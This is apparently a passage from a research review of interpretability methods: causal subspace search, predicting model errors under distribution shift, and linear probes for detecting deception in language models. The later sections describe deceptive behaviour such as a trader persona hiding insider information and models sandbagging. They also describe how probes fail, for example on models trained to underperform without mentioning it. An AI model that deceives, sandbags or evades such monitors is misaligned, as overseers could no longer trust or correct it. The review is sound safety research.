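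Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, looked for subspaces without using labels or intervention effects. They divided the activation space so that each point has a close neighbour within every part, which tends to make the parts independent. Then they changed one piece of information in an input to GPT-2 Small, patched each subspace in turn and measured how concentrated the effect was using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if the effect is spread evenly and near 1 if one subspace has nearly all of it. The coefficient averaged 0.71 over five tests and three ways of normalising the effect, compared with 0.21 for a random division and at most 0.38 for divisions based on principal components. Huang and Hahn fixed the subspaces before intervening, so their search also lacked DAS's incentive to find a dormant pathway.

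### Maps that fit any algorithm to any network

DAS can only rotate the activation space before swapping coordinates, so it depends on the linear representation hypothesis. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) replaced the rotation with a reversible neural network. They used the network to transform the activations, swapped some of the new coordinates, and then reversed the transformation.

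They proved that, under certain assumptions, this transformation can perfectly match any algorithm that solves a task to any network that solves it, provided the transformation is unrestricted. The most important assumptions are that each input produces a distinct activation at every layer and that, for every possible output, each layer has an activation that produces it. Roughly, the transformation can then act as a lookup table that identifies the inputs from their activations and supplies an activation that makes the network give the output the algorithm predicts. Perfect IIA is then no evidence of how the network solves the task.

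In practice, the problem extends beyond the theorem to networks that can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues applied flexible transformations to Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, using the task of completing sentences with the right name. They reached an IIA of 100% even in models with random weights. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer transformation gave nearly perfect IIA at every stage of training, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. But in a small network that compared pairs of inputs, IIA for one of the tested algorithms stayed near 50% with every transformation they tried, probably because the transformations were still too small.

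Ordinary DAS, which uses a linear map, was a much better test of what the model had learned in training. Its IIA approached 100% only in the fully trained model and roughly followed the model's accuracy. But the IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so the linear maps may also have learned part of the task. Repeating the whole search on a copy of the model with random weights is therefore a useful control, for the same reason that Hewitt and Liang trained probes on random labels. If the IIA is just as high in the random copy, it reflects the search procedure more than the trained model.

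Sutter and colleagues also tested on sentences that shared no names with the training sentences, and the IIA was low. The transformation had evidently learned about particular names, which a test with familiar names could not reveal. This kind of test would not have detected the problem in GPT-2's MLP, where Makelov and colleagues' direction still removed nearly half the gap on new names and templates. A dormant pathway can work on any input whose activation tracks the concept, so detecting one requires comparing the patched activations with those the component normally produces.

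## Whether subspaces found by intervention predict better under shift

An interchange intervention tests whether a subspace controls the output, but people who monitor a model usually want to know whether readings from the subspace will stay accurate on new kinds of input. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) proposed a link between the two in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, starting from the common assumption that a model generalises on a task when it has learned a correct algorithm for it. The model should then compute that algorithm's variables whenever it reaches the right answer in the usual way, whereas a feature that only correlates with right answers in one dataset may not do so in another. They therefore expected subspaces found by intervention to be the best predictors of whether a model answers a shifted input correctly.

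### Counterfactual simulation and value probing

Both of Huang and colleagues' methods begin with a "verified set" of ordinary examples that the model answered correctly. The researchers write down an algorithm for the task and use DAS to find a subspace for one of its variables. When the task is to name the person who appears only once in a sentence, the variable is whether that person's name comes first or second.

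Counterfactual simulation then scores a new input $x$ as follows:

1. Run the model on $x$ and store its answer and the part of its activation that lies in the subspace.
2. Take $k$ examples from the verified set as bases. Patch the stored part into each base and run the remaining layers.
3. Work out what the algorithm would now return for each base. If the model answered $x$ with the first name in the sentence, each base should return the first name in its own sentence.
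4. Score $x$ by the share of bases that do so:

$$\mathrm{score}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat y_{i\leftarrow x} = y_i^{*}\big]$$

Here $\hat y_{i\leftarrow x}$ is the output of base $i$ after the patch and $y_i^{*}$ is the algorithm's prediction. If 15 of 16 bases return the predicted name, the score is 0.94. The method does not use the correct answer to $x$. It assumes that if the model has computed the variable correctly for $x$, patching that value into other sentences will produce the predicted outputs.

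Value probing requires no patching once DAS has found the subspace. The researchers fit a linear classifier on verified examples to predict the variable's value ("first" or "second") from the subspace coordinates, and they use the larger of the two probabilities as the score. For example, an input with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 scores 0.95. Neither method trains on wrong answers, although Huang and colleagues chose the layer and other settings using a validation set that contained some.

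### Ten shifts in natural language

Huang and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks. The model had to decide whether a price lies between two bounds, pick the name that appears once, give a city's country, answer multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, and hide its knowledge of Harry Potter when asked which book a passage comes from. They changed each task in two ways that left the correct procedure the same. Every test set contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

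One baseline was the model's confidence, computed from its output probabilities in four ways. The table gives the best of the four for each shift, which favours this baseline. Another baseline was an ordinary probe at the last token of the prompt, trained to tell right answers from wrong ones. All figures are AUROCs.

| Task | Shift | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
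|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | another currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| Prices | typos | 0.777 | 0.840 | 0.870 | 0.875 |
| Names | Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| Names | reworded prompt | 0.650 | 0.444 | 0.805 | 0.815 |
| Countries | Japanese template | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.691 | 0.939 |
| Countries | examples from one country | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
| Exams | "Alfa", "Bravo" as option labels | 0.761 | 0.784 | 0.777 | 0.765 |
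| Exams | misleading fifth option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter | longer passage | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.846 | 0.860 |
| Harry Potter | reworded question | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.649 | 0.772 |
| Mean | | 0.767 | 0.714 | 0.745 | 0.862 |

Without shift, counterfactual simulation barely beat the ordinary probe, averaging 0.904 against 0.883. Under shift its lead grew to 0.15, as the hypothesis predicts. Confidence was also less dependable than counterfactual simulation. When the two examples in a prompt about countries were changed from Vietnamese cities to cities in Suriname, the AUROC of one version of confidence fell from 0.903 to 0.693, while that of counterfactual simulation barely changed, from 0.932 to 0.931.

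Value probing reads the same subspace but did much worse. It beat the ordinary probe by only 0.03 on average and fell behind it on both shifts of the country task. A linear classifier can therefore predict poorly from a subspace that supports good predictions when the rest of the model processes its contents.

Part of the gain also seems to come from using interventions to find the right token to read. Huang and colleagues trained another ordinary probe where they had located the variable, such as at the last token of the city's name. It averaged 0.781, compared with 0.714 for the probe at the last prompt token. In the exam and Harry Potter tasks, the variable is at the last prompt token anyway, and the two probes scored almost the same.

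Interventions are not always necessary to predict how a model behaves under distribution shift. In *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to classify strings of parentheses under an ambiguous rule. They found that purely observational tools can predict a model's behavior out of distribution.

### Models that judge their own programs

Code is a harder test, because nobody has a short algorithm for deciding whether an arbitrary program is correct. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) applied both methods to Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, two models with public weights. Each model wrote up to ten programs per problem. It then read the problem with one of its programs and answered only "Yes" or "No" to whether the program was correct. The researchers ran the programs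 against the benchmarks' tests to get the true labels.

They tried to predict two things about each program, and these coincide only when the model says "Yes":

| Program | Verdict | Is the program right? | Is the verdict right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| passes the tests | Yes | yes | yes |
| passes the tests | No | yes | no |
| fails the tests | Yes | no | no |
| fails the tests | No | no | yes |

The first prediction is useful for deciding which programs to test, and the second for deciding when to rely on the model's own review. Both models were mediocre at judging programs, with a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on passing and on failing programs) between 57 and 74%. gpt-oss normally reasons before it answers, but Campos and colleagues made it answer directly. On a sample of 498 programs, reasoning raised its balanced accuracy from 62.4 to 67.8% and typically used about 1,100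 tokens per program.

For the language shift, they fitted each predictor on programs in one language (Python, C++ or Java) and tested it on programs in the other two. They never tested a predictor on a problem used to fit it, even in another language. For the benchmark shift, they fitted predictors on either LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles, or BigCodeBench, a set of practical tasks that use software libraries, and tested them on the other.

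They used DAS to find a six-dimensional subspace at the last token of the judging prompt. They trained it on pairs of programs that the model had judged correctly, so that patching the subspace from one program into the other would transfer the verdict. Counterfactual simulation patched each new program's state into 16 fixed bases and averaged the probability that its verdict transferred. The value probe was a logistic regression that predicts the verdict from the six coordinates. To predict whether a verdict is right, they used $|p(\text{Yes}) - \tfrac{1}{2}|$, expecting the model to be right more often when its internal state clearly means "Yes" or "No".

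### Predicting whether the verdict is right

The table gives average AUROCs for predicting whether the verdict is right. The full-state probe is a logistic regression on the whole activation, trained on examples of right and wrong verdicts.

| Method | Qwen3-Coder, same language | Qwen3-Coder, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.542 | 0.536 |
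| Full-state probe | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.774 | 0.668 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.808 | 0.691 |
| Value probe | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.713 | 0.646 |

On Qwen3-Coder, the three trained methods tie when the training and test programming languages are the same. When the languages differ, the full-state probe's score drops by 0.093 and the other two drop by 0.031. The difference is clearest after training on C++, where the full-state probe scored 0.874 on C++ and 0.636 on Python, while the value probe scored 0.814 and 0.731.

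Campos and colleagues also compared the value probe with whichever non-causal method did best on each pair of languages, a stricter standard than the average of any single method. The value probe still led by 0.042, with a 95% interval of ±0.021, and it was ahead in all three splits of the problems into fitting and test sets. Counterfactual simulation had the same average lead, but its interval of ±0.043 just includes zero. The choice of layer is unlikely to explain the value probe's lead, because in 13 of 18 comparisons it beat the full-state probe's best layer on the shifted data at most of the layers tried.

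Patching therefore gave no improvement over reading the subspace directly, unlike in Huang and colleagues' tasks. To check whether any small subspace would work as well, Campos and colleagues fitted the same kind of value probe on random six-dimensional subspaces. These scored between 0.48 and 0.61 under shift, compared with 0.70 to 0.75 for the learned subspaces, so the low dimension can't explain the robustness.

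Random subspaces, however, are again a weak control, and the six leading principal components would be a stricter one. The value probe also differs from the full-state probe in both its input and its training. It learns to predict the verdict and is scored by its certainty, while the full-state probe learns directly which verdicts were wrong. The second task gives a probe more opportunity to pick up quirks of one language. The comparison lacks a full-state probe trained and scored the same way as the value probe. If such a probe transferred as well as the value probe, the gain would come from the training method.

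### Why gpt-oss shows no advantage

Neither causal method was significantly ahead on gpt-oss. One possible reason is that whether the model answered "Yes" or "No" already predicts fairly well whether its verdict is right. On Python, in the first of the three divisions of the problems, 76.8% of the model's programs passed, but it accepted only 37.6%. Together with its balanced accuracy of 62.2%, these figures imply that about 88% of its "Yes" verdicts were right, compared with about 30% of its "No" verdicts.

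By the same calculation, the shortcut of ranking every "Yes" above every "No" would have an AUROC of about 0.77 on Python, 0.69 on C++ and 0.64 on Java, averaging 0.70. The trained methods scored between 0.646 and 0.691 under language shift, so none did better than this rule, which ignores the activations. The value probe can't use the rule directly because its score treats a clear "Yes" and a clear "No" alike, which may be why it did worst of the three. For Qwen3-Coder, "No" was the more reliable word, but the corresponding rule would average only about 0.62, well below the value probe's 0.728, so the shortcut alone can't account for the positive result.

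### When control over the verdict says nothing about its accuracy

In gpt-oss, the subspaces that controlled the verdict best were the least useful for predicting whether it was right. In layers 11 and 13, DAS worked only partly, with an IIA of 0.54 to 0.64, but value probes on these subspaces scored 0.56 to 0.68 under language shift, above the 0.52 to 0.55 of random subspaces. In layers 17 to 21, IIA was 0.91 to 0.95, but the value probes scored only 0.52 to 0.58, no better than random subspaces.

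A model acts the same way on a wrong verdict as on a right one, so a subspace can determine the verdict without containing any sign that the verdict is wrong. Suppose the subspace has one coordinate $v$, and the model answers "Yes" whenever $v$ is positive. The table shows two layers at which swapping $v$ always transfers the verdict.

| | Right verdicts | Wrong verdicts | IIA | AUROC of the distance from zero |
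|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier layer | 3 or −3 | 1 or −1 | 100% | 1 |
| Later layer | 2 or −2 | 2 or −2 | 100% | 0.5 |

The results for gpt-oss fit the following explanation, though nobody has tested it directly. At the earlier layer, the model's answer is less settled when it is wrong, and a value probe can detect this. By the later layer, the answer is settled and the difference has disappeared. In Qwen3-Coder, the subspaces in layers 39 to 43 remained informative at an IIA of 0.95, so a subspace with a high IIA may or may not remain informative.

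The same point follows from how counterfactual simulation works, because it computes nearly the same success rate as IIA, but for one input at a time. If intervening with almost any input, including those the model misjudged, makes the model's verdict on the bases match its verdict on that input, then almost every input gets a high score and the scores barely distinguish between inputs.

In two of Huang and colleagues' tasks, AUROC rose with IIA across the subspaces they tried, but not once IIA was close to 1. Some early layers had a high IIA and were still poor predictors. These results qualify the statement on their poster that IIA "reliably predicts model output correctness". Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes the variable easily at those early layers whether or not its final answer is right. In that case the mistake happens after the subspace, while in the code experiment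 it probably happens before, when the model misreads the program. Either kind of mistake may leave no trace in the subspace. A high IIA could also reflect a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, as in GPT-2's MLP.

### Hard problems and pooled scores

Even the positive result for Qwen3-Coder is weaker evidence about individual programs than the AUROC suggests. Campos and colleagues computed their main scores over programs from many problems at once. A predictor can raise its pooled AUROC by recognising hard problems, even if it can't tell two programs for the same problem apart.

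Suppose that nine of ten programs for an easy problem pass and only one of ten for a hard problem does. A probe gives a score of 1 to every program for the easy problem and 0 to every program for the hard one. There are ten passing and ten failing programs, which make 100 pairs:

| Passing program | Failing program | Pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| easy problem | hard problem | 81 | correct order |
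| easy problem | easy problem | 9 | tie |
| hard problem | hard problem | 9 | tie |
| hard problem | easy problem | 1 | wrong order |

Since a tie counts half, the pooled AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90. But the within-problem AUROC, which compares only programs written for the same problem, is 0.5, so the probe would be useless for choosing between them.

Campos and colleagues ran an experiment close to this example. They fitted a probe on activations from the end of the problem statement, before Qwen3-Coder had written any code. The table shows how well the probe predicted whether a program would pass when the language stayed the same.

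| Where the probe reads | Pooled AUROC | Within-problem AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| End of the problem, before any code | 0.891 | 0.514 |
| End of the code, as the model writes it | 0.895 | 0.620 |
| End of the judging prompt | 0.886 | 0.553 |

A probe given no code did as well on the pooled measure as one given the whole program and the question about it. In Qwen3-Coder, these probes therefore mostly detect how difficult the problem is.

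The causal methods also lose their advantage in predicting whether the verdict is right when AUROC is measured within problems. Under language shift, all three trained methods scored 0.616 to 0.618 on Qwen3-Coder. On gpt-oss, the full-state probe reached 0.652, counterfactual simulation 0.635 and the value probe 0.576. The value probe's lead on Qwen3-Coder therefore comes from identifying problems on which the model tends to misjudge programs. This can still help a team decide which problems need proper testing, but it is little evidence that the subspace tracks the model's assessment of a particular program more robustly than other features do.

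The advantage also did not appear when Campos and colleagues predicted whether the program is correct. Under language shift, the value probe had the highest average on Qwen3-Coder (0.810, against 0.790 for the full-state probe and 0.755 for confidence). But it trailed the best non-causal method for each language pair by 0.010, which was not significant. On gpt-oss, it trailed by 0.068, which was significant. Within problems, every method scored between 0.58 and 0.64 on both models.

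### A new benchmark changes what a verdict is worth

Scores fell more when the benchmark changed than when the language changed. When Campos and colleagues fitted the trained methods on LiveCodeBench and tested them on BigCodeBench, the scores for predicting whether Qwen3-Coder's verdict is right fell to between 0.453 and 0.485. Confidence, which needs no training, scored 0.552. In the other direction, the value probe scored 0.695 and counterfactual simulation 0.680, only slightly above confidence at 0.669. For gpt-oss, every method scored between 0.48 and 0.61 in both directions.

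Predictions of whether the program is correct transferred better. For Qwen3-Coder, the methods fitted on LiveCodeBench scored 0.58 to 0.66 on BigCodeBench, about as well as those fitted on BigCodeBench itself (0.59 to 0.69).

The pass and acceptance rates may explain the difference. On LiveCodeBench, 55% of Qwen3-Coder's programs passed, and about 76% of its "Yes" verdicts were right. On BigCodeBench, only 40% passed, but the model accepted 72%, so only about 46% of its "Yes" verdicts were right. Its "No" verdicts were right about 74% of the time on both. A clear "Yes" therefore suggests a correct program on LiveCodeBench but weakly suggests an incorrect one on BigCodeBench. The internal state may represent the same thing on both benchmarks but relate differently to whether the program is correct.

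The model's inclination towards "Yes" still helps predict whether a program passes. On BigCodeBench, the model accepted about 82% of the passing programs and 65% of the failing ones, so passing programs tend to rank higher. This tendency doesn't depend on what fraction of programs pass, but the probability that a "Yes" is right does. Even a perfectly stable subspace can therefore fail to predict errors when the shift changes how often the model's preferred answer is right.

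### When a successful swap is evidence of robustness

Huang and colleagues' results suggest that the advantage of counterfactual simulation over confidence depends on the choice of variable. In the price, name and country tasks, they located a variable at a token inside the question, before the model has finished computing its answer. On these six shifts, counterfactual simulation averaged 0.902, compared with 0.745 for the best version of confidence, which uses output probabilities. In the exam and Harry Potter tasks, the variable is at the last prompt token, just before the answer. On those four shifts, counterfactual simulation averaged 0.802 and confidence averaged 0.800.

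The price and name tasks also have the best understood algorithms, which could explain part of the contrast. But the contrast also fits the difference between intermediate variables and variables that hold the final choice. If a model fails on Chinese names because it never computes which name comes first, the intermediate variable will be missing or garbled, and swapping it into another sentence will fail. A variable that holds the final choice, such as the verdict in Campos and colleagues' experiment, has a usable value even when the choice is wrong.

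High IIA is therefore reasonable evidence of robustness if the subspace encodes a step the model needs to get the right answer, and if the model's errors under the shift come from failing at that step. High IIA doesn't establish either condition, but researchers can check both with a modest number of labelled examples from the shifted data, by testing whether swaps fail more often on inputs the model gets wrong. For code, they would look for steps within the model's judgment, such as whether the model has detected that a loop stops one item too early, and compare programs for the same problem that differ only in whether the loop stops early.

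## Deception probes and the components that transfer

To use an interchange intervention, researchers must predict what the model should output after the swap, and nobody has written down an algorithm for lying that would let them do this. Researchers who want deception probes that work in new situations have mostly tried to choose better training data or restrict the probe to better parts of the activations.

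### The datasets

Many of them use the datasets that Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) collected for *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. Yoo and Skapars used four. The counts below exclude responses that the grader, GPT-4o, marked as ambiguous.

| Dataset | Situation | Honest | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | The model plays a character with a reason to lie. | 59 | 172 |
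| Insider trading, report | The model plays a trader and reports to its manager on a trade. | 194 | 61 |
| Insider trading, confirm | Having hidden its use of a tip, the trader must confirm that it used none. | 38 | 84 |
| Sandbagging | The prompt tells the model to underperform on some tasks only. | 375 | 246 |

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues fitted their best-known probe on much simpler material, described in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026). The prompt tells the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, and the response is the same true statement in both cases, such as one about the blue whale. The response stops five tokens early, so the probe can't learn from whether the statement turns out true. On Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, this probe reportedly reached AUROCs above 0.96 on insider trading and sandbagging.

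The same recipe did much worse on a smaller model, Gemma-2-9B. Natarajan and colleagues got a mean AUROC of 0.689 across ten deception datasets, with 0.518 on sandbagging. Probes fitted on the individual datasets scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the classes were easy to separate when labelled examples from the same dataset were available.

### A search over principal components

Yoo and Skapars asked whether a probe fitted only on role-play could do better if it ignored most of the activation. They ran all the transcripts through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged the layer 15 activations over each response, and computed the top 100 principal components of the role-play activations.

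The probe fitted on full role-play activations transferred fairly well to confirmations (0.874) but worse to insider-trading reports (0.706) and sandbagging (0.606). Probes fitted to each of these three datasets using only the 100 components scored 0.950, 0.936 and 0.869, so the components hold enough information to separate the classes in each.

To find better components, they used a greedy search:

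1. Start with no components.
2. For each remaining component, add it to the current set, fit a probe on role-play data using that set, and score the probe on labelled target data.
3. Keep the component that raises the AUROC most, and repeat until no component adds more than 0.001.

The search kept 15 components on average for the reports, 8 for the confirmations and 14 for sandbagging. The resulting probes scored 0.929 on reports and 0.832 on sandbagging, close to the scores of the target-fitted probes. Taking the same number of components in order of variance worked about as well on confirmations but far worse on reports and sandbagging.

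These scores are a rough upper bound on transfer rather than an estimate of it, because the search uses target labels that someone monitoring a model for a new kind of deception would not have. The bound is only rough because a greedy search can miss the best combination of components. Yoo and Skapars select components on four fifths of the target data and score the probe on the remaining fifth. This protects against overfitting to particular transcripts, but the held-out transcripts show the same kind of deception as those used for the search.

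The search's result may also depend less on the role-play data than it seems. Suppose each of the 100 components separates the target classes by half a standard deviation, independently of the others, and a probe fitted on meaningless labels gives them equal weights with random signs. The full probe will have an AUROC of 0.5 on average. But about half of the signs will be right by chance, and a search that keeps 14 components with the right signs will produce a separation of $0.5\sqrt{14} = 1.87$ standard deviations and an AUROC of about 0.91. Repeating the search after shuffling the role-play labels would show how much of the real result comes from this selection, but Yoo and Skapars do not report such a control.

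They describe the result as evidence for a small transferable subspace, but the three searches chose mostly different components. Five components appeared in two of the sets, and none appeared in all three. Random sets of the same sizes would share three or four. A more direct test would choose components using labels from one target and score the probe on another.

### Why probe weights are a poor guide

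Yoo and Skapars also ranked the components by the size of their weights in a fitted probe, adjusted for each component's spread, then fitted a new probe on role-play data using only the top components. When the weights came from a role-play probe, the new probe transferred about as poorly as one using full activations. This ranking favours whatever best separates the role-play classes, including cues that exist only in role-play.

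Choosing components by the size of their weights in a target probe led to a score below chance on sandbagging. The size of a weight doesn't show its sign, and a component can separate deceptive from honest responses in opposite directions on two datasets. Suppose that on component A, deceptive responses score 2 standard deviations above honest ones in role-play and 2 below them in sandbagging, while on component B they score 1 above in both. A has the larger absolute weight in both datasets. A role-play probe using only A would have an AUROC of 0.08 on sandbagging, and one using only B would have 0.76. The greedy search picks B because the search scores the role-play probe on the target dataset.

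### Choosing components by their descriptions

Without target data, a method can only use the role-play examples to predict which components will transfer. Yoo and Skapars had a language model, GPT-5-mini, make this prediction. For each component, they gave it the eight role-play examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. The model described the contrast and rated from 1 to 10 how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. They instructed it to give low ratings for surface cues and task-specific phrasing.

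Yoo and Skapars ran the rating twice and kept the 19 components that both times got a 6, the highest score any component received. One of them contrasts denying or deflecting with giving details, and another detects the hedged language of a press office. A component that contrasts talk of medical leave with talk of project status got only a 3, although the greedy search had chosen it for two targets.

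| Probe fitted on | Components | Reports | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | full activation | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Role-play | 19 chosen by description | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Role-play | greedy search with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Target | 100 leading components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

Selecting components by their descriptions closed 78% of the gap to the greedy search on reports and 25% on sandbagging. The 19 selected components also beat the 19 with the highest variance on both targets, and beat the remaining 81 on all three. The results don't include a comparison with random sets of 19. The components with the largest weights in the role-play probe are mostly among the top dozen by variance, and a random set of 19 would leave out most of them, so some of the improvement could come from dropping these high-variance components rather than from understanding the others.

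Based on their descriptions, the two targets plausibly differ in whether the model has something to deny. A dishonest insider-trading report usually denies something that an honest one admits, so a probe that detects denial would do well on it. A model that sandbags gives a wrong answer and has nothing to deny. If this explains the difference in results, the selected components capture a way of speaking that role-play and trading reports share, and the 0.881 result is weak evidence about other kinds of deception.

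These results all come from one layer of one model and one source dataset. Yoo and Skapars did not intervene on the components, so the descriptions only summarise which texts score high and low. They are not evidence that the model uses these components when it deceives.

### One direction, a subspace, a cone or entropy

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) compares four accounts of what deception probes detect in Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Deception might lie along one direction, in a subspace of several directions, or in a cone, whose directions can be added together but not reversed. Or the probes might detect entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

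A probe that used only the first principal component scored between 0.609 and 0.804, while probes with five or more components scored above 0.90. Kumar considers this a decisive rejection of the idea that a single direction represents deception, but it shows only that deception does not lie along the direction of greatest variance. Every linear probe uses a single direction, given by its weights, and Kumar's ordinary linear probes scored at least 0.998 on the same data.

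The transfer results are better evidence. For the 27-billion-parameter model, each probe scored as follows, with rows giving the training data and columns the test data:

| Fitted on | Factual questions | Role-play | Contradicted beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions, with a prompt to be honest or to lie | 1.00 | 0.460 | 0.147 |
| Role-play | 0.774 | 1.00 | 0.222 |
| Answers that contradict the model's estimated belief | 0.402 | 0.502 | 1.00 |

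None of these probes is a general deception detector, and two of the scores are strong inversions. As with truth, failed transfer between separately fitted probes doesn't exclude a shared direction that none of them found. Kumar refitted probes at the target's best layer to rule out mismatched layers as the cause, and transfer did not improve. But the baseline for that check is a mean transfer score of 0.602, while the six scores in the table average 0.418. Kumar does not explain the difference.

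To test for a subspace, Kumar took the difference between the deceptive and honest activations for each question, ran PCA on the differences, and compared each component's variance with its variance after flipping the signs of randomly chosen differences. No component stood out in any model. However, this test is unlikely to detect a consistent direction, because PCA measures variation around the average. For example, two differences of 3 and 1 along a direction have a variance of 1, but flipping the second gives 3 and −1, which have a variance of 4. The real data therefore stand out less from the flipped data when deception shifts the activations more consistently. The ratio of the first component's variance to the threshold never exceeded 1.000 in Kumar's results. The test thus gives little support to the conclusion that deception forms no coherent subspace. Kumar left the question of a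 cone undecided because the tests for it required a significant subspace.

The entropy explanation has the least support. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the absolute correlation between probe score and entropy never exceeded 0.454, and removing entropy from the activations lowered the AUROC by at most 0.004. That small drop might only mean that the probe had other cues to use, but together with the weak correlations it makes entropy an unlikely explanation.

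Kumar also asked the models to answer in eight styles, such as a pirate's or a robot's. The probe fitted on plain answers from the largest model fell to a mean of 0.485. A new probe, fitted on plain answers and four of the styles, scored 0.983 on the other four. Kumar attributes the recovery to the more varied training data, but the new probe also used layer 34 instead of layer 27. A probe fitted only on plain answers at layer 34 scored 0.921 on the same four styles, so most of the recovery came with the change of layer, and the extra styles account for the remaining 0.062.

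### Training on text the model did not write

Models rarely deceive naturally on request, so researchers often insert a prewritten response and record the activations while the model processes it. These data are called off-policy, while responses the model generates itself are on-policy. The blue whale statement is off-policy because the model did not generate it. A probe fitted on off-policy data may learn how the model represents whether a text fits its instructions, which may differ from how it represents its own plan to mislead.

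Natarajan and colleagues fitted about 2,000 probes on off-policy statements and tested them on Gemma's own responses. The pair of system prompts used in training explained 70.6% of the variation in scores, while the choice of statements explained 2.5%, the layer 2.7% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. In Llama-3.3-70B, the prompts explained 71.0%. They take these results as a sign that the probes capture an intent to deceive and not the content of the statements, but the results fit equally well with probes that capture how each prompt describes a deceiver.

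They tried to exploit this by writing prompts for 23 types of behaviour, such as concealment and bluffing, but the approach had the same limit as the greedy search. Choosing the best prompt for each dataset by its score on the test data raised the mean AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797. Choosing one prompt in advance, using 150 validation examples, raised it only to 0.721.

These experiments changed the subject matter along with the source of the responses, so they can't isolate the effect of off-policy training. A change in subject matter alone can greatly reduce a probe's performance. Kirch, Dower and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation*, tested probes for eight behaviours and found that AUROC fell most for deception when the domain changed. To measure the effect of off-policy data, one would fit two probes on the same scenarios, one using inserted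 responses and the other using the model's own, and test both on new responses from the model.

Off-policy testing can also make a probe look better than it is. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of agents under pressure, tested probes on activations recorded from GLM-4.7-Flash while it read transcripts of another model, Gemini, at work. A probe for falsified claims had an AUROC of 0.979. GLM had not falsified anything, so the probe must have used evidence in the transcripts. Even so, the probe caught only 56.8% of the falsified transcripts when allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when allowed 1%.

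### Removing the textual evidence

A deception probe is most useful when the text looks innocent, because a monitor that reads the transcript can find deception that is visible there. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, an ICML 2026 workshop study, tested probes for sandbagging, sycophancy and bias after filtering out tokens that reveal the behaviour, such as those in the system prompt or the model's written reasoning. AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

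Filtering doesn't remove all the evidence, because attention copies information between positions. The activation at a harmless word can still carry traces of an instruction to sandbag, so the true dependence on text could be larger than the measured drop.

The researchers therefore trained models to show a behaviour without mentioning it. On these models, the probes scored 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74 on unfiltered text, and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.89. A score of 0.51 is close to chance, though the extra training may have moved the signal to another direction. A model trained to underperform may also do so without any internal state that resembles a decision to sandbag.

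### Deception or an instruction to deceive

Every score so far depends on labels, and many of those labels are based on what the prompt told the model to do. In Kumar's factual questions, an answer counts as deceptive if the prompt asked for a false one. In 38% of these cases, the largest model failed to lie, and its answer still contained the correct one. The probe separated successful lies from honest answers with an AUROC of 1.000, and failed lies from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.998. The check for failed lies was crude (an answer with "World War II" counted as a lie because the answer key had "WWII"), but Kumar accepts that the probe detects the deceptive prompt and can't tell whether the lie succeeded.

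A detector of instructions can still look like a fair lie detector. Take 1,000 honest answers, 616 successful lies and 384 failed ones, and a probe that scores 1 after a prompt to lie and 0 otherwise. If failed lies count as negatives, the AUROC for actual lies is

$$\frac{1000 + 0.5 \times 384}{1384} = 0.86$$

although the probe can't distinguish any successful lie from a failed one. The informative comparison holds the instruction fixed. Jayabahu tried this in the game with the secret bit, comparing trials where the model obeyed a prompt to deceive with trials where it did not. Only two of the five tests had enough trials of both kinds, and the probes scored 0.607 and 0.080. In another control, the probes still separated honest from deceptive prompts when the response made no claim at all.

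Role-play data can avoid this problem. In the version that Bajwa and Poesio used, an honest and a deceptive answer follow the same scenario and question. A probe that detected only the instruction would score both answers the same, for an AUROC of 0.5. An AUROC above 0.5 must therefore come partly from the answers, though it could reflect the wording of a denial. Sandbagging data have a different weakness. If the prompt names the tasks the model should underperform on, the subject of a question may reveal the label, and a probe fitted to the target data can learn the subject.

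It is also unclear whether a model that plays a liar is deceiving anyone. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief to achieve some outcome. They point out that the insider-trading scenario gives the model a name and an elaborate persona, so it may treat the lie to its manager as part of a story. In a similar scenario from the MASK honesty benchmark, where a guard lies to the president about a security breach, Gemini 2.5 Pro added stage directions about the guard's posture and gaze. Three of the four Google models they asked judged most of the MASK prompts far less plausible than prompts from real applications.

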